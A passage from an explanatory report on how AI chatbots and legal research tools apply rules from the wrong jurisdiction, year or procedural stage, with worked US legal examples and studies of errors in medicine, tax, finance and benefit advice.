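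If that test applied to every rule, federal courts would have almost no procedure of their own, since a party can lose a case by breaking nearly any rule. This problem arose in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hanna v. Plumer, Executor* (1965). The plaintiff had the papers left with the defendant's wife, as a federal rule allowed, although state law required delivery to the defendant in person. The Court applied the federal rule. It explained in its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that *Erie* is not the test of whether a formal Federal Rule of Civil Procedure applies. If a valid Federal Rule covers the point, a federal court follows it.

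The Court relied on this principle again in January 2026. Delaware requires patients suing for medical malpractice to provide an affidavit from a medical professional. According to SCOTUSblog's *Berk v. Choy*, all nine justices agreed that this requirement does not apply in federal court. The article explains that Federal Rule 8 already sets out what a plaintiff must say about her claim at the outset, and that a valid Federal Rule prevails even over a state law that would count as substantive under *Erie*.

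Two lower courts had taken the opposite view in the same case. A model trained before the ruling may therefore tell a patient in federal court that she needs the affidavit. A newer model that has learned only that the Supreme Court rejected the requirement may tell a patient in a Delaware state court that she doesn't need it, and she could lose her case by not filing it.

### A contract claim under two time limits

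Suppose an engineering firm in Kansas does $200,000 of work for a Texas company, and the two agree in writing that Texas law will govern their contract. Payment is due on 1 March 2022, but the company never pays, and the firm sues in the federal court in Kansas on 1 September 2026. Texas allows four years to sue over a broken contract, while Kansas allows five for a written one. The firm is six months too late under the Texas limit but has six months to spare under the Kansas one.

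The court first has to establish that it can hear the case. It can, because the parties come from different states and the amount in dispute exceeds $75,000.

Next, it looks for a Federal Rule on the point. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set no limitation period for contract claims, so *Hanna* does not settle the matter and *York* applies. The federal court has to treat the time limit as a Kansas state court would.

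The next question is whose law a Kansas court would use. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Klaxon Co. v. Stentor Elec. Mfg. Co., Inc.* (1941), a federal court in Delaware had to decide whether a New York statute added interest to damages for breaking a New York contract. An appeals court had chosen New York law because it thought that law was the better view. The Supreme Court held that a federal court must follow the choice-of-law rules of the state in which it sits. According to FindLaw, it later applied the same rule to a federal court in Texas, in a case about a howitzer shell that exploded in Cambodia. So the court in the engineering case must use Kansas's choice-of-law rules, which generally respect the parties' choice of Texas law for the contract itself.

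The last step is to decide whether that choice includes the Texas time limit. Kansas treats limitation periods as procedural when it chooses between its own law and another state's, so it applies its own five-year limit, and the firm's claim is in time.

In *Sun Oil Co. v. Wortman* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that Kansas may apply its own time limit to claims governed by other states' law. Landowners had sued an oil company in Kansas for interest on royalties it had paid late. Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana law governed most of their claims, and those states' time limits would have barred the part about payments made in July 1976. The Court allowed Kansas to apply its five-year limit but did not require it to.

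Kansas also has an exception, called a borrowing statute, that applies the time limit of the state where a claim arose if that limit has already passed. The exception does not affect a Kansas resident who has held the claim from the start, so the engineering firm keeps its fifth year. If the firm were based in Oklahoma and its claim had arisen in Texas, it would lose that year.

A court's own time limit can also be shorter than that of the place where the claim arose. In a 1953 case on FindLaw, a federal court in Pennsylvania applied that state's one-year limit to a claim over an accident in Alabama, and the plaintiff lost.

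### The same label for different problems

The time limit in the Kansas example is substantive when a federal court decides whether to follow state law, and procedural when a Kansas court chooses between its own state's limit and Texas's. The Court had already noted in *York* that the words "substance" and "procedure" are used for very different problems. It explained in *Sun Oil* that the distinction has a different purpose in each setting. Its purpose between federal and state courts is to produce the same result in both, while among states it marks out what each may regulate, and several states may have a legitimate claim to regulate the same thing.

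The burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, can also count as substantive or procedural depending on the setting. Federal courts treat it as substantive under *Erie* and take it from state law, but states usually treat it as procedural when deciding which state's law applies.

Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result in *Sun Oil* but not with all of the reasoning, argued that limitation periods don't fit either category because they serve both the procedural aim of sparing courts from stale claims and the substantive aim of freeing people from worry about old wrongs.

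So the statement "limitation periods are substantive" is correct as a summary of *York*, but not as a rule for choosing between Kansas and Texas law. A model that used it that way would apply the four-year limit and wrongly tell the engineering firm that it had lost its right to sue.

Other legal systems classify time limits differently. In 1973, New Jersey's highest court stopped treating them as automatically procedural. English courts also used to apply their own limits to foreign claims, until Parliament passed the Foreign Limitation Periods Act 1984. Under the Act, an English court that applies another country's law generally applies that country's time limit too, unless the result would conflict with public policy. For most contracts made since December 2009, the Rome I Regulation, an EU law that Britain kept after leaving, leads to the same result. A model that cited the 1984 Act for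 a contract made in 2020 would therefore give the wrong source, even though the outcome would be the same.

The table shows what would happen to the engineering firm's claim in different courts, assuming that each had the power to hear it.

| Court | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas state court | Kansas, five years | In time |
| Federal court in Kansas | Kansas, five years | In time |
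| Texas state court | Texas, four years | Too late |
| Federal court in Texas | Texas, four years | Too late |
| English court | Texas, four years | Normally too late |

Whether the firm can sue depends on where it plans to sue as well as on which law governs the contract, so a chatbot needs both facts to answer.

### Mistakes about the stage of a case

Even within one court, the rule that applies depends on the case's procedural posture, meaning the stage it has reached and the decision the judge has to make. If the Seattle tenant claims that her landlord had no reason to keep the deposit, American courts would typically ask different questions about her claim at each stage.

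| Stage | What the court asks |
|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | If everything she alleges is true, does she have a claim? |
| Summary judgment | Does the evidence leave a real dispute about any fact that matters? |
| Civil trial | Is her version more likely than not to be true? |
| Appeal against a judge's finding of fact | Was the finding clearly wrong? |

If prosecutors charged the landlord with theft over the same deposit, they would have to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt. He could be acquitted and still owe her the money.

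A judge who refuses to dismiss the tenant's case only assumes that the landlord had no reason to keep the deposit, so a model is wrong to cite the ruling as a finding that he had none. It would make the opposite mistake if it told the tenant that she needs proof to survive a motion to dismiss, because the judge decides that motion on her allegations rather than on evidence.

State and federal courts may also use different tests under the same name. Since 2007, federal courts have dismissed claims that are not plausible on the facts alleged. Washington's Supreme Court declined to adopt that test in 2010 and kept an older one that is easier for plaintiffs to meet. In both systems, the landlord would file a motion to dismiss under a rule numbered 12(b)(6), so a model would find few signs in the wording that it had the wrong test.

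The commercial research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested in spring 2024 made several errors of this kind. Lexis+ AI said that an appeals court can change an award of legal fees as long as it gives reasons, and cited a Nevada trial court's decision. That decision had set out the standard for a trial court making the initial award. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, the same tool described a case about deadlines in the tax court.

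Ask Practical Law AI, another of the tools, misstated which kinds of case an evidence rule covers. Federal courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but in homicide prosecutions and civil cases they admit what a dying person said about the cause of death. The tool answered that lawyers commonly use this exception in homicide cases but that it could in theory apply to any case, which would wrongly include a robbery trial.

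A model can also mistake a question of substance for one of procedure. One test question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law.

Other errors attributed statements to the wrong source. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The court had only described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. In another answer, the tool reported that an appeals court had found a federal statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. It also attributed a trial court's ruling on emotional harm to Alaska's Supreme Court, which had reversed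 that ruling.

A tool that reports a losing argument as the court's holding is not mixing up two rules, because the argument was never a rule. But the way to catch the error is similar: the reader has to check who made the statement and whether the court accepted it. All of these examples come from tools more than two years old, and they illustrate kinds of error without showing how common each one is.

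### The bankruptcy rule that does not exist

In the United States, a person who goes bankrupt can ask the court for a discharge, an order that frees them from most of their debts. Under Rule 4004 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, a creditor who opposes the whole discharge must normally file a complaint within 60 days after the first date set for a meeting of creditors. Rule 4007 sets essentially the same limit for some complaints about a single debt.

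Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool had invented a paragraph of Rule 4007. The invented paragraph states that the deadlines for these complaints are "jurisdictional", meaning that they limit the court's power to hear a case. Rule 9030, in the same set of rules, provides that the bankruptcy rules neither extend nor limit the courts' jurisdiction.

A deadline is called jurisdictional if missing it leaves the court without the power to hear the case. A party can normally raise that problem at any time before the case ends, even on a final appeal. With an ordinary deadline, a party who waits too long to object loses the objection.

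The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) depended on this difference. Andrew Kontrick, a surgeon, filed for bankruptcy in April 1997. Robert Ryan, a former associate to whom he owed money, opposed the discharge of his debts. In May 1998, after the deadline, Ryan added a claim that Kontrick had hidden money from his creditors by paying his salary into an account in his wife's name. Kontrick answered the claim without objecting that it was late. Only after the bankruptcy court ruled against him in February 2000 did he argue that the missed deadline had left the court with no power to decide the claim.

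The justices unanimously rejected this. Only Congress can set the limits of a lower federal court's power, and Congress had put no deadline in the statute that lets bankruptcy courts hear objections to a discharge. The 60-day limit comes from rules made by the Supreme Court, which govern how a court processes claims rather than which claims it can hear. The Court accepted for the sake of argument that Kontrick would have won if he had objected in time, but held that he gave up the objection by waiting until he had lost.

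A bankrupt person who believed Westlaw's answer could make the same mistake. Thinking he could object to a missed deadline at any time, he might wait until an appeal and find that he had lost the right to object.

The invented paragraph seems to have come from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the tool had retrieved. Courts then disagreed about whether such time limits were jurisdictional. One federal appeals court had held in 1994 that Rule 4004's limit was, and another ruled in 1996 that Rule 4007's was not. The tool appears to have presented one side of this old disagreement as the text of a rule. Its answer involves both fabrication, because the paragraph does not exist, and conflation, because it states a view from before *Kontrick* as current law.

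A model can easily learn this error from legal texts. The Supreme Court admitted in *Kontrick* that courts, including itself, had often called strict deadlines jurisdictional without meaning that the court lacked power. The label persisted after the ruling. *Eberhart v. United States* (2005) describes how an appeals court suspected that *Kontrick* had undermined the older cases on a criminal procedure deadline, but followed them anyway because the Supreme Court had not expressly overruled them.

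Some deadlines are jurisdictional. Congress set the usual 30-day limit for civil appeals by statute, and an appeals court has no power to hear an appeal that misses it. A model that treats every deadline as non-jurisdictional will therefore still make errors. It has to distinguish deadlines set by Congress from those set only by court rule, and even a statutory deadline is not always jurisdictional.

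*Kontrick* concerned Rule 4004, while Westlaw's answer was about Rule 4007. The Court noted that the two rules' time limits are practically identical, and the American Bankruptcy Institute concludes that the ruling covers Rule 4007 by implication. Magesh and colleagues say more cautiously that Rule 4007's deadlines are unlikely to be jurisdictional. A good answer would have cited *Kontrick* and explained the step from Rule 4004 to Rule 4007.

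### What tests of procedure measure

There is little direct evidence on how often models confuse rules of procedure. LegalBench, a large collection of legal tests that Guha and colleagues published in 2023, includes some questions on the subject. In one set, the model reads the parties' home states and the sums they claim, and must decide whether a federal court can hear the case on that basis. This tests the first step of the engineering firm's case, but not the later choice between two time limits.

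LegalBench scores usually don't separate procedure from substance. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) lists the benchmark's six categories, which include spotting an issue, recalling a rule and applying it. Each category can involve procedural or substantive rules. A leaderboard in *LLMs4All* (2025) gives only one overall score per model, such as 82.0% for Grok 3 Mini, so a model could score that high and still do badly on procedure.

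Bar exams, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, test civil procedure as a separate subject. A high score in that subject shows that a model knows the rules. But if a question states that the case is in federal court and that the defendant has asked for summary judgment, the model doesn't have to work out which rules apply. A client who describes a dispute to a chatbot is unlikely to mention either fact.

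Some recent tests report separate results for civil and criminal cases, but these results don't show whether models confuse the two. In *ChJGBench* (2026), models wrote judgments for Chinese cases. On the three measures used for every type of case, they did best on criminal cases, followed by administrative and then civil ones. Civil scores may be lower because civil disputes are more varied, rather than because models applied criminal rules to them.

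*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) examined whether models that answer a legal question correctly also cite the right provision. On civil law, the share of correct answers that didn't cite it ranged from 45% for a Qwen model to 95% for a Llama model. The prompt asked for reasoning but not for an article number, so these figures include answers that cited no provision. They don't show how many of the answers that cited a wrong provision relied on a rule for another kind of proceeding.

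In *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI*, Kuzma objects more generally to grading only a model's conclusion, because this ignores matters such as procedure and the burden of proof. For the engineering firm's claim, "in time" is the correct answer in the Kansas federal court, but a model could reach it by wrongly assuming that Kansas law governs the whole contract, or that federal law sets a five-year limit. The first mistake would show up if the firm asked how Texas law affects its damages, and the second if it asked about suing in Texas.

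## The same error in tax, medicine, finance and public benefits

Tax offices, medical societies, drug regulators, insurers and benefit agencies also make rules with a limited scope. A model can therefore give a taxpayer or a patient a real rule that applies to someone else.

| Rule | What its scope depends on | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tax threshold | Country or state, tax year, family status | Usually every year |
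| Clinical guideline | Type of patient, country or medical society, edition | Every few years, or continuously in online reference works |
| Drug approval | Country, illness, often the patient's age | Whenever a regulator adds or withdraws a use |
| Financial product | Where the firm has a licence to sell it, where the customer lives | Licences seldom, interest rates within weeks |
| Benefit eligibility test | State and sometimes county, household, immigration status | Usually every year, and whenever the law changes |

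The US tax agency, the IRS, had to update its programs, forms and instructions for more than 100 changes to the tax code in 2025, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2026 Filing Season*. In medicine, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., 2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 texts of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. Between them, the editors had revised 283 American topics, and 140 of the revisions changed the substance of the advice.

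### Whether a clinical guideline has a jurisdiction

Unlike a statute, which binds people within its territory whether or not they agree with it, a clinical guideline only advises. A doctor may have good reasons to depart from it, such as a patient's other illnesses. A French doctor does not break the law merely by following an American guideline.

Some national differences nevertheless have a firm basis in law or local conditions. German doctors often prescribe the painkiller metamizole, but the United States took it off the market in 1977, so American pharmacies can't sell it however well it works. National guidelines on antibiotics draw on local laboratory data about resistant bacteria, as Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025) explain in *GP or ChatGPT?* A drug that works well against an infection in Norway may fail more often elsewhere.

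Other differences reflect how hospitals organise care. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a suspected stroke. American protocols favour a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can start dissolving a clot. French protocols favour an early MRI scan, which reveals more about the cause and the likely outcome. Either scan can be reasonable, but recommending one may disrupt a hospital that has arranged its staff and equipment around the other.

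Experts can also disagree about the evidence. In a test by the British consumer organisation Which?, Meta's chatbot advised against vaping as a way to quit smoking, although the National Health Service (NHS) recommends it. American health agencies have been more cautious about vaping, so the same advice would have surprised fewer people in the United States. The advice misstates what the NHS recommends, but that alone doesn't make it bad medical advice.

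A doctor may therefore find a foreign guideline persuasive, as a Washington court may find a Californian ruling persuasive, but shouldn't mistake it for the local standard. That standard can have legal force. In France, according to Bazerbachi and colleagues, malpractice depends on what a reasonable clinician working in France would do. A model conflates the two countries' standards if it presents an American guideline as French practice, but not if it recommends a treatment on its merits and says that French guidelines differ.

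### Medical advice for the wrong country

BMJ Best Practice has separate American and international editions for topics on which advice differs. Bergamaschi and colleagues used 82 of these topics to write 731 patient cases, each with one answer key per edition. They tested seven of Google's Gemini models and named the region in the prompt. The models' answers matched the American key 11.1 percentage points more often than the international one.

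When the team supplied the full text of the right edition, the averages rose to 82.4% for American cases and 77.0% for international ones, from about 69% and 58%, judging by the reported gains. A gap of 5.4 points remained, so some international cases may just be harder, and the original gap doesn't measure conflation alone. Some answers clearly did conflate the two countries' guidance, using British terms such as NHS pathways and the emergency number 999 while applying thresholds more typical of the United States. The team did not report how many answers did this.

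One of the seven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded all the answers, including its own. Its grades matched physicians' grades exactly in 89% of 200 cases, but all 200 came from the American edition, so its reliability in grading international advice is less certain.

Bazerbachi and colleagues chose 30 cases in which an American medical society and one from elsewhere gave conflicting advice on scans. When the prompts named no guideline or country, GPT-o3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 each followed the American advice in 27 of the 30 cases. When the prompts were in French, they still did so in 24 to 26. Language mattered much less here than in the audit by Wang and Suresh, where it largely determined the default jurisdiction.

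Following American advice isn't necessarily an error when the doctor could be anywhere, but in a second test the prompt named the guideline to use. The table shows how many of 30 answers were correct.

| Model | American guideline | Other guideline | Other, with web search | Other, with full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 23 | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26 | 9 | 15 | 26 |

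The models followed most of the foreign guidelines once they had the text, so much of the problem was probably that they lacked information about them. Some of the failures were scans that neither guideline recommended, so they are not conflation. All three models date from early 2025 or before. Newer models also do better on American guidance in Bergamaschi and colleagues' results, but the two tests are too different to show whether the problem has shrunk.

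Nguyen and colleagues gave six older models 24 general-practice cases and told them the country. No model cited the correct Norwegian antibiotic guideline in more than 13% of cases, while ChatGPT cited the correct American one every time. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports that no model named the right guideline more than 60% of the time for any country or organisation. A model that doesn't know the local guideline may cite a better-known one instead, but a wrong title alone isn't enough to show that this happened.

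### Outdated medical findings

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested whether models repeat conclusions that later research has changed. Their dataset, MedRevQA, contains 16,501 questions that a language model generated from summaries of systematic reviews by the medical organisation Cochrane. A systematic review pools the studies on a question. The possible verdicts for each question are supported, refuted or not enough information.

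Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once. Its verdict had changed for 512 of them, which form a second collection, MedChangeQA. In 2011, for example, a review called for better studies of whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, reviewers had enough evidence to conclude that the drugs may reduce the risk.

Eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions. A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would do so a third of the time. When Vladika and colleagues scored the same answers against both sets of verdicts, six models matched the old set better, by at most 4.8 points out of 100. Two matched the new set better, one of them by 7.4 points. The test shows that the models did badly on these questions, but not that they were mostly reproducing memorized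 old answers.

Across the full collection, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. One of the models, OLMo 2, has public training data, in which older reviews appear more often than recent ones. Both findings fit the idea that models learn old conclusions more firmly, although recent questions may also be harder.

Unlike an outdated medical finding, an outdated statute can still govern older events. The 2019 review's advice would have been better for a child in 2011 too, had it existed. A model that always prefers the newest evidence will therefore usually be right in medicine. The main exception is a malpractice case, in which the court asks what a competent doctor would have done at the time.

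Guidelines come in dated editions, so outdated answers are easier to identify. On 630 cases about newly revised guidance, the models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested followed the new advice 70.9% of the time on average. Giving the models web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points, and giving them the revised text raised it by 15.0. When given the old edition instead, every model scored lower than it did with no text.

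### Tax rules from another country or year

Prior and colleagues took two of their six German statutes from tax law, so some of the outdated answers they found concern tax. Most other reports of chatbots getting tax questions wrong don't separate errors of scope from other errors.

In NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, chatbots cited an expired tax credit for new electric cars and missed a recent deduction for overtime pay. Both answers would have been right under earlier law, so both are examples of conflation. The chatbots were also off by nearly $3,000 on the standard deduction, the amount most Americans can subtract from their income before tax. That figure could have come from another year or filing status, or simply been wrong.

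Several answers told the testers to file in the wrong state. A similar problem had already appeared in 2024, when a Washington Post writer asked two tax-software chatbots where a daughter at college in another state should file. According to NYSSCPA's *Tech Columnist*, one gave irrelevant advice and the other gave a wrong answer.

In CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, the accountant Darren Lewis recalls a business owner who came to him with a tax plan from an AI tool. The plan relied on American rules and would not have worked for a Canadian resident. This is a case of conflating two countries' tax rules, but it is one accountant's anecdote, and he caught the mistake before it did any harm.

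The same article cites a survey of 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers, 76% of whom had clients who used public AI tools for tax advice. Dext, which commissioned the survey, sells bookkeeping software and was launching its own AI product. Most of the errors respondents reported involved business expenses and payroll, according to the news site The Logic. The survey therefore doesn't show that chatbots often give Canadians American rules.

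Tax agents also make other kinds of mistakes. In a test by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right on 64.0% of American tax returns, the best result of nine models. Its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average, which suggests difficulty with that rule more than confusion about years or places.

Government chatbots can make mistakes too. Britain's draws only on official guidance and scored 90% for accuracy in its final testing. When a writer from Which? asked it about tax on rental income, it left out new reporting rules that had applied since April 2026 to landlords earning more than £50,000. It explained those rules in detail when asked about them directly. The first answer was incomplete, but it didn't confuse old rules with new ones, since it never presented the old reporting system as current.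 According to the AI Incident Database's *Canadian taxpayers*, the Canadian tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, reportedly gave the public inaccurate or incomplete information. That description doesn't establish that Charlie used the wrong year's or country's rules.

### Savings, pensions and insurance

In 2026, Which? asked five chatbots 15 common questions about personal finance. Its experts gave them between 58% and 67% of the available marks for accuracy. The marks measure the quality of the answers, not the share that were right.

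One question about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions deliberately left out the country. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who had heart treatment a year ago could conclude from these answers that she doesn't need to mention it. The investigator says in Rowe's *Can AI replace financial advice?*, a Which? podcast, that the answers were much better when the question specified the UK.

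In another error, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave out-of-date rates for capital gains tax, which people pay on the profit from selling assets. The rates changed in October 2024. For higher-bracket taxpayers, the rate on shares rose from 20% to 24%, so the tax on a taxable gain of £10,000 rose from £2,000 to £2,400. The old rate still applies to a sale made in September 2024.

Other mistakes in the test were not conflation. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist, which is closer to fabrication. It also sent users with lost pensions to an advice service that had closed. That answer was outdated, but the error concerned an organisation rather than a rule.

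Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes an earlier Which? test, from September 2025, that put 40 questions to six AI tools. The tools often overlooked differences between the UK's regions, especially on legal questions. They also made mistakes about which companies a rule covers. Only some broadband providers have signed a voluntary code that lets customers leave without penalty if their connection is too slow, but two tools told users they could leave any contract. In both cases, the tools applied a rule beyond its scope.

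One of the trick questions asked how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an Isa, a tax-free British savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure. There is no sign that they confused it with the limit from another country or year.

Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative of the 2026 test, and OpenAI got different answers when it tried to repeat the results. Both are fair reasons not to treat the scores as error rates, but the insurance and tax answers still show that popular products can make these mistakes.

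### State rules on benefits

In the United States, the same family may qualify for a benefit in one state but not in another. Feng's test of Medicaid income limits remains the best evidence of models confusing states. For parents' limits, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly gave an outdated figure for the right state in 12 of 51 cases and another state's figure in only three. GPT-5.6 Sol made these errors in 13 and four cases, respectively. One reason for the outdated figures is that some states set these limits in dollars, so the equivalent percentage of the poverty level changes every year. In six further cases, each model gave a common federal threshold where the state had its own limit.

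Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) covers SNAP, the federal food assistance programme that states and, in some places, counties administer. Policy experts checked the grading criteria for 459 scenarios, and the published results from June use 230 of them. The table gives the average pass rates.

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation with follow-up questions | 52.7% | 58.4% |

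Asking follow-up questions helped far more than searching. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* tests models with the question "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" States can relax the federal limit on savings, so the answer depends on the applicant's state and household, and it helps to ask about both. Propel reports that newer models handle the question much better. On the Vals AI benchmark, the top score rose from 68.1% in June to 76.9% in October, with Claude Opus 5.

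Vals AI found that models struggled most with local office procedures, recent changes in the law and questions that combined several rules. The pass rates don't show whether a failed answer used another state's rule, an old rule or no real rule. The closest evidence on immigration is the 51.7% pass rate on citizenship and immigration status, but that category had only six questions, all about food assistance rather than visas or residence.

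### Who notices the error and who pays

An answer about the wrong country often contains a clue, such as the name of a foreign agency. Lewis's client missed the clue even though the advice clearly referred to American tax rules. The error is harder to notice when a model describes a British hospital in British terms but applies an American threshold. A Medicaid limit from the wrong state is just a percentage, so it looks no different from the right one.

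Professionals can catch some of these errors. Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care doctors write treatment plans for 200 cases, then revise them after seeing an AI's advice. The share of plans that followed the guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and only 3.0% of plans got worse. But all the cases used American guidance, so the study didn't test whether doctors would spot advice meant for another country. If they miss it, the patient suffers the harm and the doctor may face a malpractice claim.

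In tax, the user normally pays for a chatbot's mistake. The OECD's *Romanian Taxpayers Penalized After Relying on AI Chatbot for Tax Advice* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes two people who owed penalties and interest after following a chatbot's advice. In Britain, according to Which?, the tax authority may have to honour its own wrong advice if a taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. That is unlikely to protect even users of the government's own chatbot, because the app repeatedly tells them to check its answers.

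An insurance customer may get a second chance to notice the chatbot's mistake, because the application form asks about her health. If she relies on the chatbot's shorter period when she fills in the form, she may not discover the mistake until she claims and the insurer refuses to pay in full. British consumers have no established way to get compensation from the AI company.

A chatbot can do more harm by wrongly telling someone that she earns too much for a benefit than by wrongly telling her that she qualifies, because she may never apply. She then loses the benefit without receiving a refusal she could appeal, and the agency has no record of the mistake. If she is wrongly told that she qualifies, she may lose some time but will usually learn the truth when she applies.

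## Why looking the law up does not settle which law applies

Having the chatbot look up the rule before it answers helps prevent these errors, but sometimes only a little, as with web search in the food assistance test. A search can easily find text on the right subject but from the wrong state, year or kind of case.

### How a search loses a rule's scope

Before anyone asks a question, the operator of a typical retrieval system splits its documents into short passages. A program converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. It then does the same with the user's question and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

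similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|),

where *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. The result is 1 if the directions are identical and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The model receives the passages with the highest scores.

This calculation doesn't measure whether a rule governs the question, so California's section on deposits can score almost as high as Washington's when the Seattle tenant asks about her deposit. Adding "in Seattle" to her question may not help much, because the text of a statute often doesn't name the state that passed it. The state's name may appear only in the title of the code, or in a database field that isn't used in the calculation.

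A search tool can retrieve a case because of superficial similarities in wording. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge. They suspect the search retrieved it because the plaintiff was called Luther and the short court order contains the word "judge" nine times.

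Successive versions of the same statute are even harder to tell apart. Cymbler and colleagues point out that the versions' vectors are each other's nearest neighbours and that the versions have the same article number. Storing every past edition of a code can make the search worse. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a critique of legal retrieval from Brazil's Federal Senate, de Martim (2026) writes that each edition repeats every provision the legislature left unchanged, so the top results may fill up with copies of the same text.

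Splitting documents into passages can also separate a rule from its conditions. De Martim's example is Article 150 of Brazil's constitution, which protects churches from taxation. The article's opening clause identifies the governments it binds, a later line forbids them to levy taxes, and a line after that mentions "religious entities and temples of any cult". A model that receives only the last line, which contains no rule, has to guess what the constitution does for churches.

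Splitting a legal text into passages at the wrong place can make an exception look like a general rule. California lets some small landlords take two months' rent as a deposit. If a passage includes the two-month limit but not the conditions, a model could reasonably infer that every landlord in the state may take two months' rent.

Even when the search supplies the right passage, the model may not follow it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that the model learned from far more text about a general rule than about its exceptions, and relies on that training over the passage. They asked Ask Practical Law AI whether people under a domestic violence restraining order can be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit. The tool answered yes. Its source described both a federal ban on possessing guns and the Fifth Circuit's decision that the ban was unconstitutional. The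 tool may have relied on its training or overlooked the exception. The US Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2024, about two months after the test, so the same answer would have been much closer to the law that summer.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

That question was one of 202 that Magesh and colleagues put to three commercial tools in spring 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not later keep only those the tools got wrong. They also tested GPT-4 without retrieval for comparison.

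Seventy of the questions depended on place or time. Nineteen were on points on which the circuits disagree, 11 on recent changes in the law, and 10 on federal trial courts' local rules that differ from the national rules. The other 30 came from Supreme Court cases and tested whether a tool could state the law as it stood after those decisions.

The table gives the share of answers that were false or misgrounded, calculated from the counts that the team published for each task.

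| Type of question | Number | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 20% | 14% | 34% | 43% |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | 19% | 26% | 41% | 49% |
| False premise | 22 | 18% | 5% | 23% | 9% |
| Facts about a case | 30 | 3% | 13% | 17% | 57% |
| All | 202 | 17% | 17% | 33% | 43% |

Retrieval helped most with facts about a case, such as the year of a decision, which a tool can copy from a record. It helped less with questions about place or time. Westlaw and Practical Law made more errors on these questions than on general research, while Lexis did about equally well on both.

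Practical Law's 26% is lower than GPT-4's 49% partly because the tool often failed to give a complete answer. On 42 of the 70 questions, it declined to answer or left its main claims without a source. Of the remaining 28 answers, 18 (64%) were false or misgrounded. The same rate was 22% for Lexis, 48% for Westlaw and 51% for GPT-4. Each tool answered a different set of questions, so these figures don't rank them fairly, but they show that a lawyer had little reason to trust a full answer from Practical Law.

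Lexis gave no false or misgrounded answers to the ten questions on local rules, and only two of its answers were incomplete. The researchers had revised these questions to name the court. Their first draft referred to places such as "the Southern District of Indiana", which a reader could take to mean Indiana's state courts rather than the federal court there.

Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each error. One category, inapplicable authority, covers answers that rely on a source from the wrong place or court, the wrong statute, or an overruled decision. It contributed to 38% of the errors by Lexis, 34% of those by Practical Law and 23% of those by Westlaw. Westlaw made about twice as many errors overall, so its lower share doesn't mean that it was better at finding applicable law. The problem affected roughly 6% to 8% of each tool's 202 answers.

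This is the study's closest measure of conflation, but a tool can cite the wrong statute without applying that statute's rule, and it can conflate rules without citing anything. The categories also overlap, so one error could count as both a poor search and inapplicable authority. When a tool missed a crucial detail, the researchers couldn't tell whether the excerpt had left it out or the model had failed to use it, because the vendors did not reveal which passages they gave to the model.

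Retrieval sometimes worked as intended. One question, based on an older Supreme Court case, concerned the time limit for a certain kind of claim by a dismissed employee. Congress had since amended the statute to settle the point. The answer from Lexis+ AI identified the question's mistaken premise and cited the amended section.

The error rates are out of date. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and all three products relied on models that are now more than two years old. The rates also don't show how often the tools made errors in ordinary legal work, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions to check the vendors' claims that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations.

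### A valid case that repeats an overruled rule

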